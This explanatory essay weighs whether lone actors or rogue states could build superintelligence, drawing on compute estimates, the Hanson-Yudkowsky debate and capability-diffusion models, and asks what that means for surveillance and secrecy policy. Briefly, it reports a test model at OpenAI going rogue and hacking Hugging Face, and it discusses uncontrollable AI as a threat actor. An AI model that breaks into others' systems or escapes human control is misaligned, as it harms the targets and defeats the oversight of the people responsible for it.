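# Could a lone hacker or a rogue state build superintelligence, and what does the possibility do to surveillance and secrecy policy?

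## What is the threat, and who counts as a lone hacker or a rogue state?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence that far surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the 1960s, the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Researchers disagree about how far off superintelligence is, as CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* (2026). The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks it could emerge within one to ten years, while Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says today's systems are nowhere near the general capabilities of humans. Alexander Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, has written that "superintelligence is arriving", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

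Most of the worry about superintelligence concerns the large companies openly trying to build it. A smaller and older argument is about whether one programmer, a small team or an isolated government could build it too, and if so, how closely states would have to watch people and how much they would have to keep secret.

Who counts as a threat depends partly on how superintelligence is defined. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and direct the United States to seek agreements against it worldwide (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks,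 or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Matching human performance is a much lower threshold than far surpassing the best humans, so more actors could reach it, and sooner. The ban would apply to any "person or entity", including hobbyists as well as companies.

### Making a model and running one

Building and running AI systems requires computing power, or compute. Researchers measure total compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as an addition or a multiplication. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10^15 of them per second at its peak.

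Developers use compute for training and inference. During training, thousands of chips usually work together to adjust an enormous set of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs are good. Inference is running the finished model, and each copy needs far fewer chips than training does.

Training a model is like recording an orchestra. The recording takes a hall, eighty musicians and a crew of engineers, but it produces a file that anyone who gets hold of it can play on a phone as well as the record label can. The model's weights are the file, and running the model, or inference, is playback. An open-weight model is a recording that the label has put up for free download. Unlike a recording, though, a model does work, so it matters how many copies an actor can run. A company with a hundred thousand chips can run vastly more copies than a thief with eight, so the two can be very unequal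 in power even if they hold the same weights.

A small actor could get superintelligence in three ways. It could discover, on its own, a new method that needs only modest hardware. It could repeat a known method after better techniques and cheaper chips have lowered its cost. Or it could copy or steal a model that someone else has trained.

### The actors

A lone actor is one person. "Lone hacker" can mean two different kinds of people, someone who breaks into a laboratory's network and steals the weights, or someone who builds a system from scratch at home. Better laboratory security stops only the theft.

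A small group is a team or organisation without a state behind it, such as a criminal gang, a sect or a start-up. The big AI companies are not arms of a state either, but they do not count as small groups because they are the leaders with whom everyone compares small actors.

A rogue state is a government that is outside the rules other states try to enforce, or breaks them. American officials have used the phrase since the 1990s for hostile governments, such as those of Iran and North Korea, which they accuse of backing terrorism or seeking weapons of mass destruction. The label has less basis for AI, because no treaty forbids building superintelligence. The closest rules are export controls. The United States has applied them even to finished models, barring foreign nationals from using one made by the American company Anthropic, according to Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty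 to Ban Superintelligence*.

A rogue builder is also different from a rogue AI. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) treats a powerful system outside human control as a new class of threat actor, one that defence planners, who think about human enemies, have left out. Either danger can occur without the other. CBS News describes a recent incident in which a model under test at OpenAI, one of the best-known companies in the field, went rogue and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

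### Three claims that people run together

There are three different claims about what a small actor could do. The first is that it could reach superintelligence before the large companies and the great powers. The second is that it could get there some time after them, once the methods are known and the hardware is cheaper. The third is that it could do great harm with AI that falls well short of superintelligence. Evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for the others.

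Few people now defend the claim that a lone hacker or a rogue state would build superintelligence first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues instead that the most powerful AIs will probably come from projects run at the request of states seeking more international influence. That would rule out the lone hacker but not quite the rogue state, which may want influence as much as any other state and is more likely to lack the means to build superintelligence than the motive.

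Freely available models follow the best ones closely, which is the most relevant fact for the claim about coming later. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in an update prepared under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. This is suggestive, but it describes present-day models, and being able to download a model doesn't show that a hobbyist could train one. The lag might also be longer for a superintelligence, because its owners would have stronger reasons than any current company to keep the weights to themselves.

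The claim about weaker AI has the broadest support. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) reports a consensus that more advanced AI would raise the risk of catastrophic terrorism by non-state actors. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study (a survey of experts in repeated rounds) with 272 participants, includes the concern that AI could let non-experts make existing weapons and help experts make new ones. One anonymous participant doubted that even practical precautions could keep the death toll from dangerous AI capabilities below 100. These are judgements rather than measurements, but they do not depend on superintelligence being possible.

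Policies differ in which of these claims they need, and most need some further condition as well.

| Policy | Claim it needs | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Watching private computers and their users | A small actor reaches superintelligence, first or later | Ordinary equipment is enough |
| Tracking AI chips and large data centres | A small actor, most plausibly a rogue state, reaches superintelligence, first or later | The work takes a great many chips |
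| Keeping research methods secret | A small actor gets there first by building on published work, or later by repeating it | The actor could not work the methods out unaided |
| Guarding the weights of models | A small actor gets there later by theft, or does harm with a weaker stolen model | The thief has enough chips to run what he steals |
| Using the leaders' head start to build defences | A small actor gets there later | The head start is long enough |
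| Blocking dangerous requests to existing models | A small actor does harm with weaker AI | The actor cannot simply use an unprotected model |

Watching private computers is the most intrusive policy in the table, and its condition is the hardest to meet. If superintelligence requires a warehouse full of chips, a state gains little by searching laptops for it. Surveillance also requires a government able to carry it out. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* cites research finding that more terrorism comes from states too weak to punish the groups inside their borders. A government that cannot police an armed group is unlikely to know what is on its computers.

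### A brain in a box in a basement

The idea that a few people could build superintelligence on their own owes much to a debate between the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. They argued on a blog in late 2008 and in person at the trading firm Jane Street in 2011. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects both exchanges. "Foom" was their word for an AI that improves itself very quickly.

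Yudkowsky said in 2011 that he and his colleagues tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement", a phrase he said he had stolen. In this scenario, a programming team much like those already working on general AI has some deep new insights, combines them with other scientists' published work, and after a while in its basement produces a program clever enough to rewrite itself. The rewritten program is better at rewriting, which creates the feedback loop that Good had suggested. Money and machinery matter little in this scenario. Yudkowsky guessed that about ten more insights were missing, certainly not a thousand, so the important thing was to find bright researchers and let them work. As part of his evidence, he pointed out that chimpanzee brains have almost the same areas as human ones, yet chimpanzees do no science, so a modest change of design might again bring an enormous jump. Speed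 would also help, since a program that thought like a person but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about thirty-one seconds.

Hanson agreed that machines would eventually do most of the world's thinking, but he doubted that one machine in a basement, starting out knowing hardly anything, could outcompete the rest of the world, which has computers too. He compared the scenario to the island lairs of Bond villains and to Captain Nemo, who invents submarine technology and much else with a handful of helpers. In the history of farming and industry, he said, the places that went first gained only a limited advantage, because others copied them and because they needed a large economy around them. His example from computing was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968 and planned to use its tools to build better tools, but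 had lost most of its funding by the early 1970s. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which is powerful because so many useful things have accumulated there. He argued that a city in the desert with a better street plan would not attract many residents.

He still gave the basement scenario "a small chance" and thought that somebody should work on it. He also conceded that if scientists learned to copy a human brain into software when computing was already cheap, whoever did it first could run a great many copies at once, though he thought this timing relatively unlikely. Yudkowsky answered the talk of Bond villains by pointing out that one species had beaten all the others, and that AI projects of the day wrote their own code and borrowed little from each other.

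Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about whether such a powerful program is possible and partly about whether one project would get it far ahead of the rest. Anyone who thinks it is possible but doubts that one project would get so far ahead should expect small actors to arrive late, not first. Hanson had listed leaks among the things that stop one competitor from getting far ahead, since rivals copy whatever works best. If he was right, secrecy holds back imitators but also makes a single runaway winner more likely. He thought secrecy was wise for a technology with strong military uses in the middle of a total war, and usually a mistake otherwise. Yudkowsky had in mind secrecy by the small team itself. He told the audience, to laughter, that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish.

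Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, reports that most AI safety researchers now place the basement scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". He still believes in much of it himself, because a brain-like method might need only one gaming chip to train. Yudkowsky's institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has also shifted its attention to the world's leading AI companies. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) begins with those companies' stated goal.

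### From the garage to global surveillance

Sam Altman took up the question in *Technology predictions* and neighbouring posts on his blog in 2015, before the founding of OpenAI, which he now runs. Two of the posts, both titled "Machine intelligence", deal with superhuman AI, which he called probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought "a lone wolf in a garage" might work it out, but that a group of very smart people with a lot of resources was more likely to, probably with US companies involved. He also thought governments would probably outspend any private company once they got serious.

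He nevertheless wanted governments to look for groups anywhere that seemed to be training such a system or getting help from one. He even proposed that the first superhuman AI should detect others under development but take no further action. He cited SILEX, a laser method of enriching uranium, as a precedent for classifying private research.

In another post of that period, "The Software Revolution", Altman was more alarmed about small groups and less hopeful about secrecy. He argued that building an atomic bomb takes a nation's resources mainly because enriching uranium takes huge amounts of energy, rather than because the knowledge is secret. He saw no such energy barrier for AI. A few hundred people with laptops, in an office building anywhere in the world, might be enough to develop an AI that could end human life. He also wrote that making the knowledge illegal would not work, which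 is hard to reconcile with his use of SILEX as a precedent. His point about laptops also looks dated, now that companies train their best models on thousands of specialised chips.

That same year the founders of OpenAI announced that they wanted to spread the benefits of AI as widely as possible. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) answered with a parable about a "Model T nuke", a bomb that any household could build from a step-by-step guide. Well-meaning elites send the guide to everyone so that no country can monopolise the weapon. But any mistake in building the bomb blows up half the planet, and within a week both halves have been destroyed. Nobody in the story means any harm, so police looking only for people with bad intentions would have missed these households.

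In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect and audit all projects above a certain threshold of capability or compute, and tracking compute and energy use would help it find them. Models well below the threshold would not need licences or audits. The proposal assumes that a dangerous project would be large enough to detect.

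The three also explain why they do not propose to stop superintelligence. They argue that the benefits are too tempting, the cost of building it falls every year, and the number of builders is growing rapidly. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. OpenAI, which had an obvious commercial interest in building superintelligence, was giving a reason to go ahead, not recommending such a regime. But a reader who thinks that superintelligence must not be built can accept the same premises and support the surveillance.

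If one superintelligence in the wrong or merely careless hands could be catastrophic, the argument goes, punishing the builder afterwards is useless, so states must rely on preventive policing, which means watching anyone who might build one and stopping them first. If a lone actor can do it, states must watch everyone with a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis extends this worry to any technology that would let a few people devastate civilisation. By the same reasoning, if each published method and leaked model helps the next builder, no government can safely share what it knows, even with governments that have the same fear.

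## What is the least computing power that superintelligence could need?

The case for watching everyone depends on how little compute superintelligence could need. Nobody knows the figure, but the human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human-level thinking is physically possible without a giant data centre.

A machine might draw far more power than the brain's 20 watts to do the same work. The brain keeps its memories in the same connections that do its computing, whereas a chip has to fetch numbers from separate memory. Researchers who reason from brains to machines mostly compare the amount of computation rather than power use.

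### How much computing the brain does

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and estimated the answer in several ways. The method he relies on most counts the signals between brain cells. These signals are brief electrical pulses, called spikes, sent across connections called synapses. A brain has roughly 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on between 0.1 and 1 spikes per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. If reproducing what a synapse does with each spike takes 1 to 100 FLOP, matching the whole brain takes 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

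Carlsmith finds this range plausible. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP per second, the peak speed of one H100, is enough to match the brain at its tasks. A cleverer design than the brain's might need less, so this figure may not be the minimum. His estimate also assumes that somebody has written the right software, which may be very hard. He warns that he is not a neuroscientist and that the experts he found may lean towards low figures.

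Landauer's principle suggests an upper limit on the brain's computing power. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least about 3×10^-21 joules, so on 20 watts the brain can erase at most about 7×10^21 bits per second. If every operation in the brain erases at least one bit, the brain can't do more operations per second than that. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but he thinks there is less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10^21 FLOP per second to match the brain.

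Other people's guesses are further apart. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Steven Byrnes, 2023) collects some of them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a common name for AI at about the human level. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence could probably fit human-level thinking onto a 286, a chip from 1982, and that human engineers might fit it onto a 1995 home computer after a hundred or a thousand years of trying. Byrnes knew of no written argument for either claim, and he doubts that a 286 would be enough, since it can address only 16 megabytes of memory. At the other extreme, the median estimate of 108 people on the forecasting site Metaculus was that, five years after the first human-level machine appears, running one would take 3×10^17 FLOP per second, or about 300 H100s.

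### Thirty years of brain computing on chips

All these figures are for running a mind that is already trained. The simplest guess about training is that a machine could learn with as much computation as a person uses while growing up and mastering a profession.

Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so 10^15 FLOP per second adds up to 10^24 FLOP. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data. If they average 40% of their peak speed, eight H100s, about as many as fit in one server, would do 3.2×10^15 FLOP per second and take about ten years to reach that total. A thousand would take about a month.

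For comparison, the largest published estimate for training any model, as of September 2025, was about 5×10^26 FLOP, for Grok 4, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. That is 500 times as much as the thirty years of brain computing. But the answer changes enormously over Carlsmith's range:

| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Thirty years of it (FLOP) | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s | Compared with Grok 4 |
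|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^22 | 5 weeks | 7 hours | 1/50,000 |
| 10^15 | 10^24 | 10 years | 1 month | 1/500 |
| 10^17 | 10^26 | 1,000 years | 8 years | 1/5 |

A hobbyist could finish over the summer on a rented server if the lowest figure is right, but only an organisation with about 100,000 H100s could finish in a month if the highest is. Carlsmith thinks 10^21 FLOP per second is unlikely but not impossible, and at that rate the total is 2,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

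Even 10^26 FLOP is less than xAI is thought to have used for Grok 4, which is not a superintelligence. If Carlsmith's range is right, the big companies already have enough compute to match a human lifetime of learning, but they lack a method that learns as efficiently as a person does.

### What the example leaves out

The example of a newborn's brain leaves out the search that produced its design. Evolution tried out nervous systems in an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, by Byrnes, argues that the inherited design is probably simple enough for a small team of programmers to recover by trial and error. One person who replied to his later essay, *Foom & Doom 1*, objected that evolution had access to far more data than a single lifetime offers. Another answered that evolution also seems extremely wasteful, so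 human engineers should need much less. Neither consideration gives a reliable estimate.

The example also assumes a single training run that succeeds. Somebody with eight H100s could make only one attempt every ten years. Researchers test most ideas on small models first, which takes far less computing power, but some faults appear only at full size. If finding the right method takes a hundred full-size attempts, the total rises from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP.

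Another assumption is that a machine could learn from as little experience as a person, which current systems cannot do. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much. Byrnes similarly compares the brain computation needed to raise a child to be a competent engineer of 20 with that of one year of the engineer's work, and gets a ratio of about 20. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, put the same ratio for AI at "several hundred million", which Byrnes thinks was an extrapolation from language models. At that ratio, a machine that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second would need about 10^31 FLOP of training, which is 20,000 times the estimate for Grok 4 and far beyond any lone actor. A child also has a body and parents who answer questions, and a lone builder would need substitutes for both.

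Finally, the example ends with a single mind at the human level. If one H100 can run it, the owner of eight H100s can run eight copies that never tire, which is useful but isn't superintelligence. Go offers only a hint of how much more compute superintelligence would need, because it is a single game with perfectly clear rules. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher and the main critic in the replies to *Foom & Doom 1*, looked at how fast DeepMind's self-taught Go programs improved as they trained. He estimated that getting from a skilled human player to far beyond the best one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If the same held for thinking in general, 10^24 FLOP would become between 3×10^25 and 3×10^26, which would take a thousand H100s two to 24 years.

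### Byrnes's case for a cheap superintelligence

Byrnes thinks most of these extra computing needs will turn out to be small. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he starts from the claim that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, will never become superintelligent. He says they get nearly all their power from imitating human text, which quickly brings them to the level of what people already know but leaves no clear way to go much further. He doesn't defend this claim at length, and much of the rest of his argument matters only if it is true, because otherwise the companies with the most chips will probably build superintelligence first.

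He then argues that a much better method exists, because the brain uses it. The cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, consists of about 100 million repeating units with similar layouts. Byrnes takes this as a sign that the cortex applies one general learning method everywhere. The instructions for the whole brain also have to fit into a small genome. People with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, none of which their ancestors needed on the savannah. He calls the missing method a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" and admits that nobody knows how it works.

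Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that this method needs very little compute. He starts from Carlsmith's count of signals, lowers its upper end to 10^14 per second, and allows 1 FLOP for each, which gives an upper bound of 10^14 FLOP per second. He suspects that even this is far too much, because a program can carry out the brain's method directly without imitating every cell. Similarly, he notes, a laptop can multiply two numbers far faster than it can simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. A single gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 4090, performs about 8×10^13 FLOP per second. He gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC with this card could run an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, once people have had about three years to refine the method.

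Memory is a weaker part of the argument. Byrnes first guessed that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information. He raised this to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised 9,000 books. An H100 holds only 80 gigabytes, though Byrnes stands by his overall conclusion. The AI writer Jacob Cannell argues that memory alone would raise the requirement to around 1,000 chips. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* pointed out that graphics chips reach their advertised speeds only on dense matrix multiplication, in which every number is used, whereas only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment. If that matters, the 40% in the worked example is too optimistic as well.

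Byrnes expects researchers to use about ten H100s for a couple of weeks of training. At 40% of peak speed, those chips would perform about 5×10^21 FLOP, or 1/200 of the total in the worked example. His timetable therefore works only if the true figure for the brain is near the bottom of Carlsmith's range, or if the machine learns with much less computation than a child.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes writes that once the new method does anything that looks like a step towards general intelligence, getting from there to superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a forecast that assumes language models, puts the same gap at millions of person-years. Byrnes compares his method to AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go from scratch. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but going past that level takes little extra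 research. (Greenblatt's figures for Go are for extra compute, not research.) Byrnes therefore expects it to take at most two years to get from an AI that almost everybody ignores to one that nobody can control.

Unlike Yudkowsky's argument in 2008, his doesn't require an AI that rewrites itself, because the method would be powerful enough as its inventors built it. He guesses that the method is 5 to 25 years away and that, once people know it, tens of thousands of actors around the world could train a superintelligence from scratch.

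### Why hasn't anyone found it?

If such a method existed, somebody would probably have found it already. Byrnes concedes that enormously profitable breakthroughs rarely go undiscovered for years after they become possible, but he gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. Suitcase wheels are a weak comparison because nobody was spending billions of dollars on them. His better example is the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that remains unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. It may still have a short and elegant proof, and a simple method of intelligence may be similarly hard to find.

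This defends the method, but it doesn't show that a lone inventor is likely to find it. Byrnes himself says that people have spent decades and billions of dollars trying to work out how the cortex learns, and that all of them have failed. Someone working alone could still succeed where a whole field has failed, as mathematicians sometimes do, but that is unlikely in any given year.

A better explanation for the delay, from a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, is that until recently hardly anyone could afford to test such ideas at full scale. A training run of 3×10^23 FLOP, roughly a human lifetime of computation by that commenter's figures, cost about $200,000 in 2025 and should cost about $30,000 by 2030. (At the 2025 price, the worked example's 10^24 FLOP would cost about $700,000.) If expensive compute caused the delay, small groups have only recently had a chance to discover the method. The commenter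 still put the chance of human-level AI within ten years at only about 20% if progress with current methods stalls.

### Hasn't progress come from scale?

The past decade is also evidence against Byrnes's view, because companies have improved their models largely by using more chips and data. Another commenter noted that several newer designs for language models perform about as well as the standard design, the transformer, but not much better, and concluded that most gains come from scale rather than clever design. Greenblatt adds that AI has attracted huge investment before superintelligence, which a gradual path gave reason to expect and the old basement scenario did not. He counts this as evidence of about two to one for the gradual path, which should shift an undecided person somewhat but would hardly move someone already convinced.

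Byrnes answers that these trends describe one family of methods. Even within that family, different designs get different results from the same compute, and he expects a new kind of learning to follow a different trend. In a note added to *Foom & Doom 1* in July 2026, he argues that any long series of efficiency gains in language models came mostly from their dependence on huge amounts of data and compute, so a brain-like method would not need to repeat it.

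This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the record rules out a method that needs little compute, but it also means that nothing in the record supports one. The only evidence that little compute could be enough comes from the brain, which is a working example but doesn't show how to build one.

### New methods start weak

Greenblatt's main objection is that new technologies usually work badly before they work well, and he sees no reason for an exception here. The first version of a brain-like method might need 1,000 times as much compute as a brain. In the worked example that would be 10^27 FLOP, twice the estimate for Grok 4, so only the largest companies could run it. They would have reason to, because even a wasteful version could do valuable work. Greenblatt expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster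 will have trained an AI that does large parts of AI research.

Another commenter supports him with an argument from evolution. Natural selection works in small steps and keeps only changes that help immediately. If the brain's method combines, say, 20 tricks, most of them must have been useful before the others arrived. Engineers who find a few of them should therefore get a somewhat useful AI, and companies would notice.

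Byrnes replies that "useful" now means better than a language model. A half-finished brain-like system might learn a bit, as a rat does, and still be useless compared with a chatbot. By the time it could do something chatbots can't, it would be nearly complete. This is the strongest part of his case, because it explains how people could overlook a dangerous line of research even if it were done openly.

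Greenblatt thinks engineers would combine the half-finished system with language models, or feed it human text, to get results sooner, and that this would make progress smoother and more visible. Byrnes suspects imitation would get in the way, because a system trained to imitate learns to repeat a strange remark instead of asking what it means, as a person would. Neither has evidence on this point, since the method they are discussing doesn't exist.

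Byrnes compares language models to the older Go programs, and the future method he expects to AlphaGo, which beat those programs and then the best human players. Greenblatt observes that this comparison supports his own position, because it suggests a new method that wins with vast computing power, which nobody has at home.

He gives about a 3% chance that a small team, with less hardware than 32 H100s, builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group has powerful AI. He would go slightly higher in deference to people who disagree. He assumes that governments have not held the leading groups back. He also leaves out cases where a small team gets there first but more slowly, so the chance of a small team getting there first at any speed should be somewhat higher.

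Language models have kept improving, and in early 2026 Byrnes stopped saying that they would "plateau". He acknowledged that, if forced to guess in advance, he would have underestimated them. He still expects them to struggle more the further a task is from anything people have done and written down. His first premise could still be true, but it is harder to defend, because each year of progress gives the large companies another chance to reach superintelligence without the new method.

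### Very small models that beat large ones

People who believe intelligence needs little computing power can point to the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million weights described in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025). It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. It scored 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Those scores beat several large models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% as many weights. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report of the competition built around these puzzles, lists *Less is More* as the first-prize paper.

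The network solves a puzzle by repeatedly revising its answer. It stores the puzzle, its current answer and a set of numbers that serve as working notes. In each of up to 16 rounds, it updates the notes several times and then uses them to correct the answer. This lets it fix earlier mistakes, whereas a language model writes its answer piece by piece, and one wrong piece can spoil the whole answer. After training on only 1,000 difficult Sudokus, a version with 5 million weights solved 87% of 423,000 test puzzles, compared with 55% for an earlier small model.

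So a small model with the right method can outperform much larger ones on a particular problem. But this model learned each kind of puzzle from examples with a single correct solution, and the version that did best at Sudoku is a different network from the one tested on ARC-AGI. The model can't read a sentence or plan a week's work, and nothing suggests that a larger version would learn to.

Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues examined a public copy of the model in *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) and found its skill to be narrower still. The model receives an identification tag with each puzzle. It solved 40% of 400 puzzles with the correct tags, but none of the same puzzles with blank or random tags. The researchers suggest that the model uses each tag to look up a stored procedure for that puzzle, though they did not look inside the network to check. The 40% also depended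 on letting the model try 1,000 altered versions of every puzzle and taking a vote. With a single try it got 29%. The first step of the model's repeated revising already gave 38%, so the later steps added little. These results apply to one copy of the model and one set of puzzles, but a system that fails completely without the right tag does not have general ability.

Later work has simplified the design without extending it to a broader range of tasks. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) still tests on Sudoku, mazes, ARC-AGI and a few other kinds of puzzle.

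Chess is an earlier example of the same point. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who said in 2018 that a computer can beat every human at chess with a "brain" much smaller than an insect's. People find chess hard because their brains were not made for it. Christiano added that people surely make better use of their brains in science than in chess, but that nobody knows how much better. The tiny puzzle models don't show how much better either.

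### What would have to be true for a lone actor to be first

To train a superintelligence on eight H100s within a year, someone would need a method that is far more efficient than today's and runs well on ordinary chips. It would have to learn about as efficiently as a child, because at the ratio Karnofsky gives for current AI, even the largest companies would fall far short. Training would have to take less than about 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the total in the worked example, and going from human level to well beyond it would have to add little to that.

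The lone actor would also have to find the method before many thousands of professional researchers, who can try more ideas at once. The inventor would have to keep early versions hidden, unless they looked so unpromising that no large company copied them and ran them on 100,000 chips. Meanwhile, the companies would have to fail to build superintelligence with language models.

Some of these conditions go together. If a method needs only two weeks of training on ten chips, failed attempts also take little computing power, which makes the method easier to find. The possibility is therefore worth taking seriously. But everyone who is searching gets the same help, and any given loner is one of very many. If a small actor does come first, it is more likely to be a university group or a start-up that studies learning in the brain than a lone hacker.

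Coming later is much easier, since a small actor that repeats a published method needs little more than the chips.

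## How fast do frontier capabilities reach smaller developers?

Anyone who wants to repeat a leading company's training run can wait until it gets cheaper. Training a program to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million worth of compute in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to have matched it for a tenth of the price. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give these examples in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, which works out who gains when training gets cheaper.

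### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

In their model, an actor spends i dollars on training. The money buys compute, b = f_h(i), which depends on the price of chips. The compute produces an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), which depends on the quality of the training methods, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Because chips get cheaper and methods get better, the same i gives a higher p every year.

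A fixed level of performance costs less every year, so more actors can afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. A fixed budget also buys better performance every year, which they call the performance effect. This benefits everyone, including the biggest spenders.

They illustrate this with an unspecified "Capability X". At first nobody can train a model that has it. As methods improve, the company with the largest budget can, later a mid-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest company has models far beyond X.

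If the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of g every year, an individual with 1/R of the leader's compute can match the leader's present level once g^T = R, which takes T = log R / log g years. With a thousandth of the compute and a tenfold saving each year, that is three years. The leader benefits from the same improvements in method, so if neither of them raises their spending, the leader still has a thousand times as much compute and is still three years ahead.

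Pilz and colleagues conclude that large developers will usually discover dangerous capabilities first and have some time to prepare before others get them. For example, a company could use its best model to find and fix weaknesses in software before attackers with a weaker model discover them. This only works if the company notices what its model can do and if defence is about as easy as attack. Defence may be much harder in biology, because even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

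Specialised tools can be an exception to the rule that large developers come first. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. A specialised tool for designing pathogens might not need much more. But a superintelligence would be highly general, so the exception matters mainly for the claim that small actors could do great harm with weaker AI.

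### What happens when the assumptions fail

The basic model assumes that everyone's spending stays constant, that everyone gets each improvement at once, and that actors can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues know that none of these assumptions is true, and they consider what happens when they drop each one.

The leading developers have raised their spending much faster than anyone else. GPT-4 reportedly cost OpenAI up to $100 million in 2023, about 20 times as much as GPT-3. A small actor can still reach GPT-3's level just as soon, but the leaders will be further ahead by then. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

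Small actors also progress more slowly because improvements in method reach them later. OpenAI published the design of GPT-2 in 2019, along with details of its data and training, but revealed almost none of this about GPT-4. Pilz and colleagues think such methods now spread mostly through leaks, employees who change companies, and rivals who make the same discovery.

The assumption that everyone uses roughly the same methods could also fail in the small actor's favour. Byrnes expects somebody to find a method that the leaders don't have, and the model excludes this by giving every actor the same f_a. So the model can't refute him, but it does support the narrower conclusion that the biggest spender reaches a given capability first if methods are roughly equal.

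The least realistic assumption is that actors can use only their own models. They can also pay to use a company's model over the internet, download an open-weight model, or steal a closed one. A small actor who does any of these gets a capability long before he could afford to train it. His delay then depends on when someone with more money releases a model or loses control of it.

### How quickly the compute requirement falls

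For an actor who does want to train a model, the important number is g, and estimates of it vary widely. Ho and colleagues studied language models from 2012 to 2023 and reported in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 every year. Epoch AI's December 2025 estimate was about 6, with wide uncertainty. Another analysis that month, covering models from 2023 to 2025, produced estimates of 16 and about 60, depending on the averaging method.

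For the last two figures, the analyst combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with each model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten tests. For each of a dozen or so score levels, he picked out the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them, then fitted a line to see how fast the minimum compute was falling.

The lines differ widely. The requirement fell by a factor of about 9 a year at a score of 20, almost 30,000 at 45, and 2 at 50. Some of the lines are based on only two or three models. The median factor is 16, and an average that gives more weight to the levels the analyst trusted most is just under 60. He forecast a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would be between 2 and 200.

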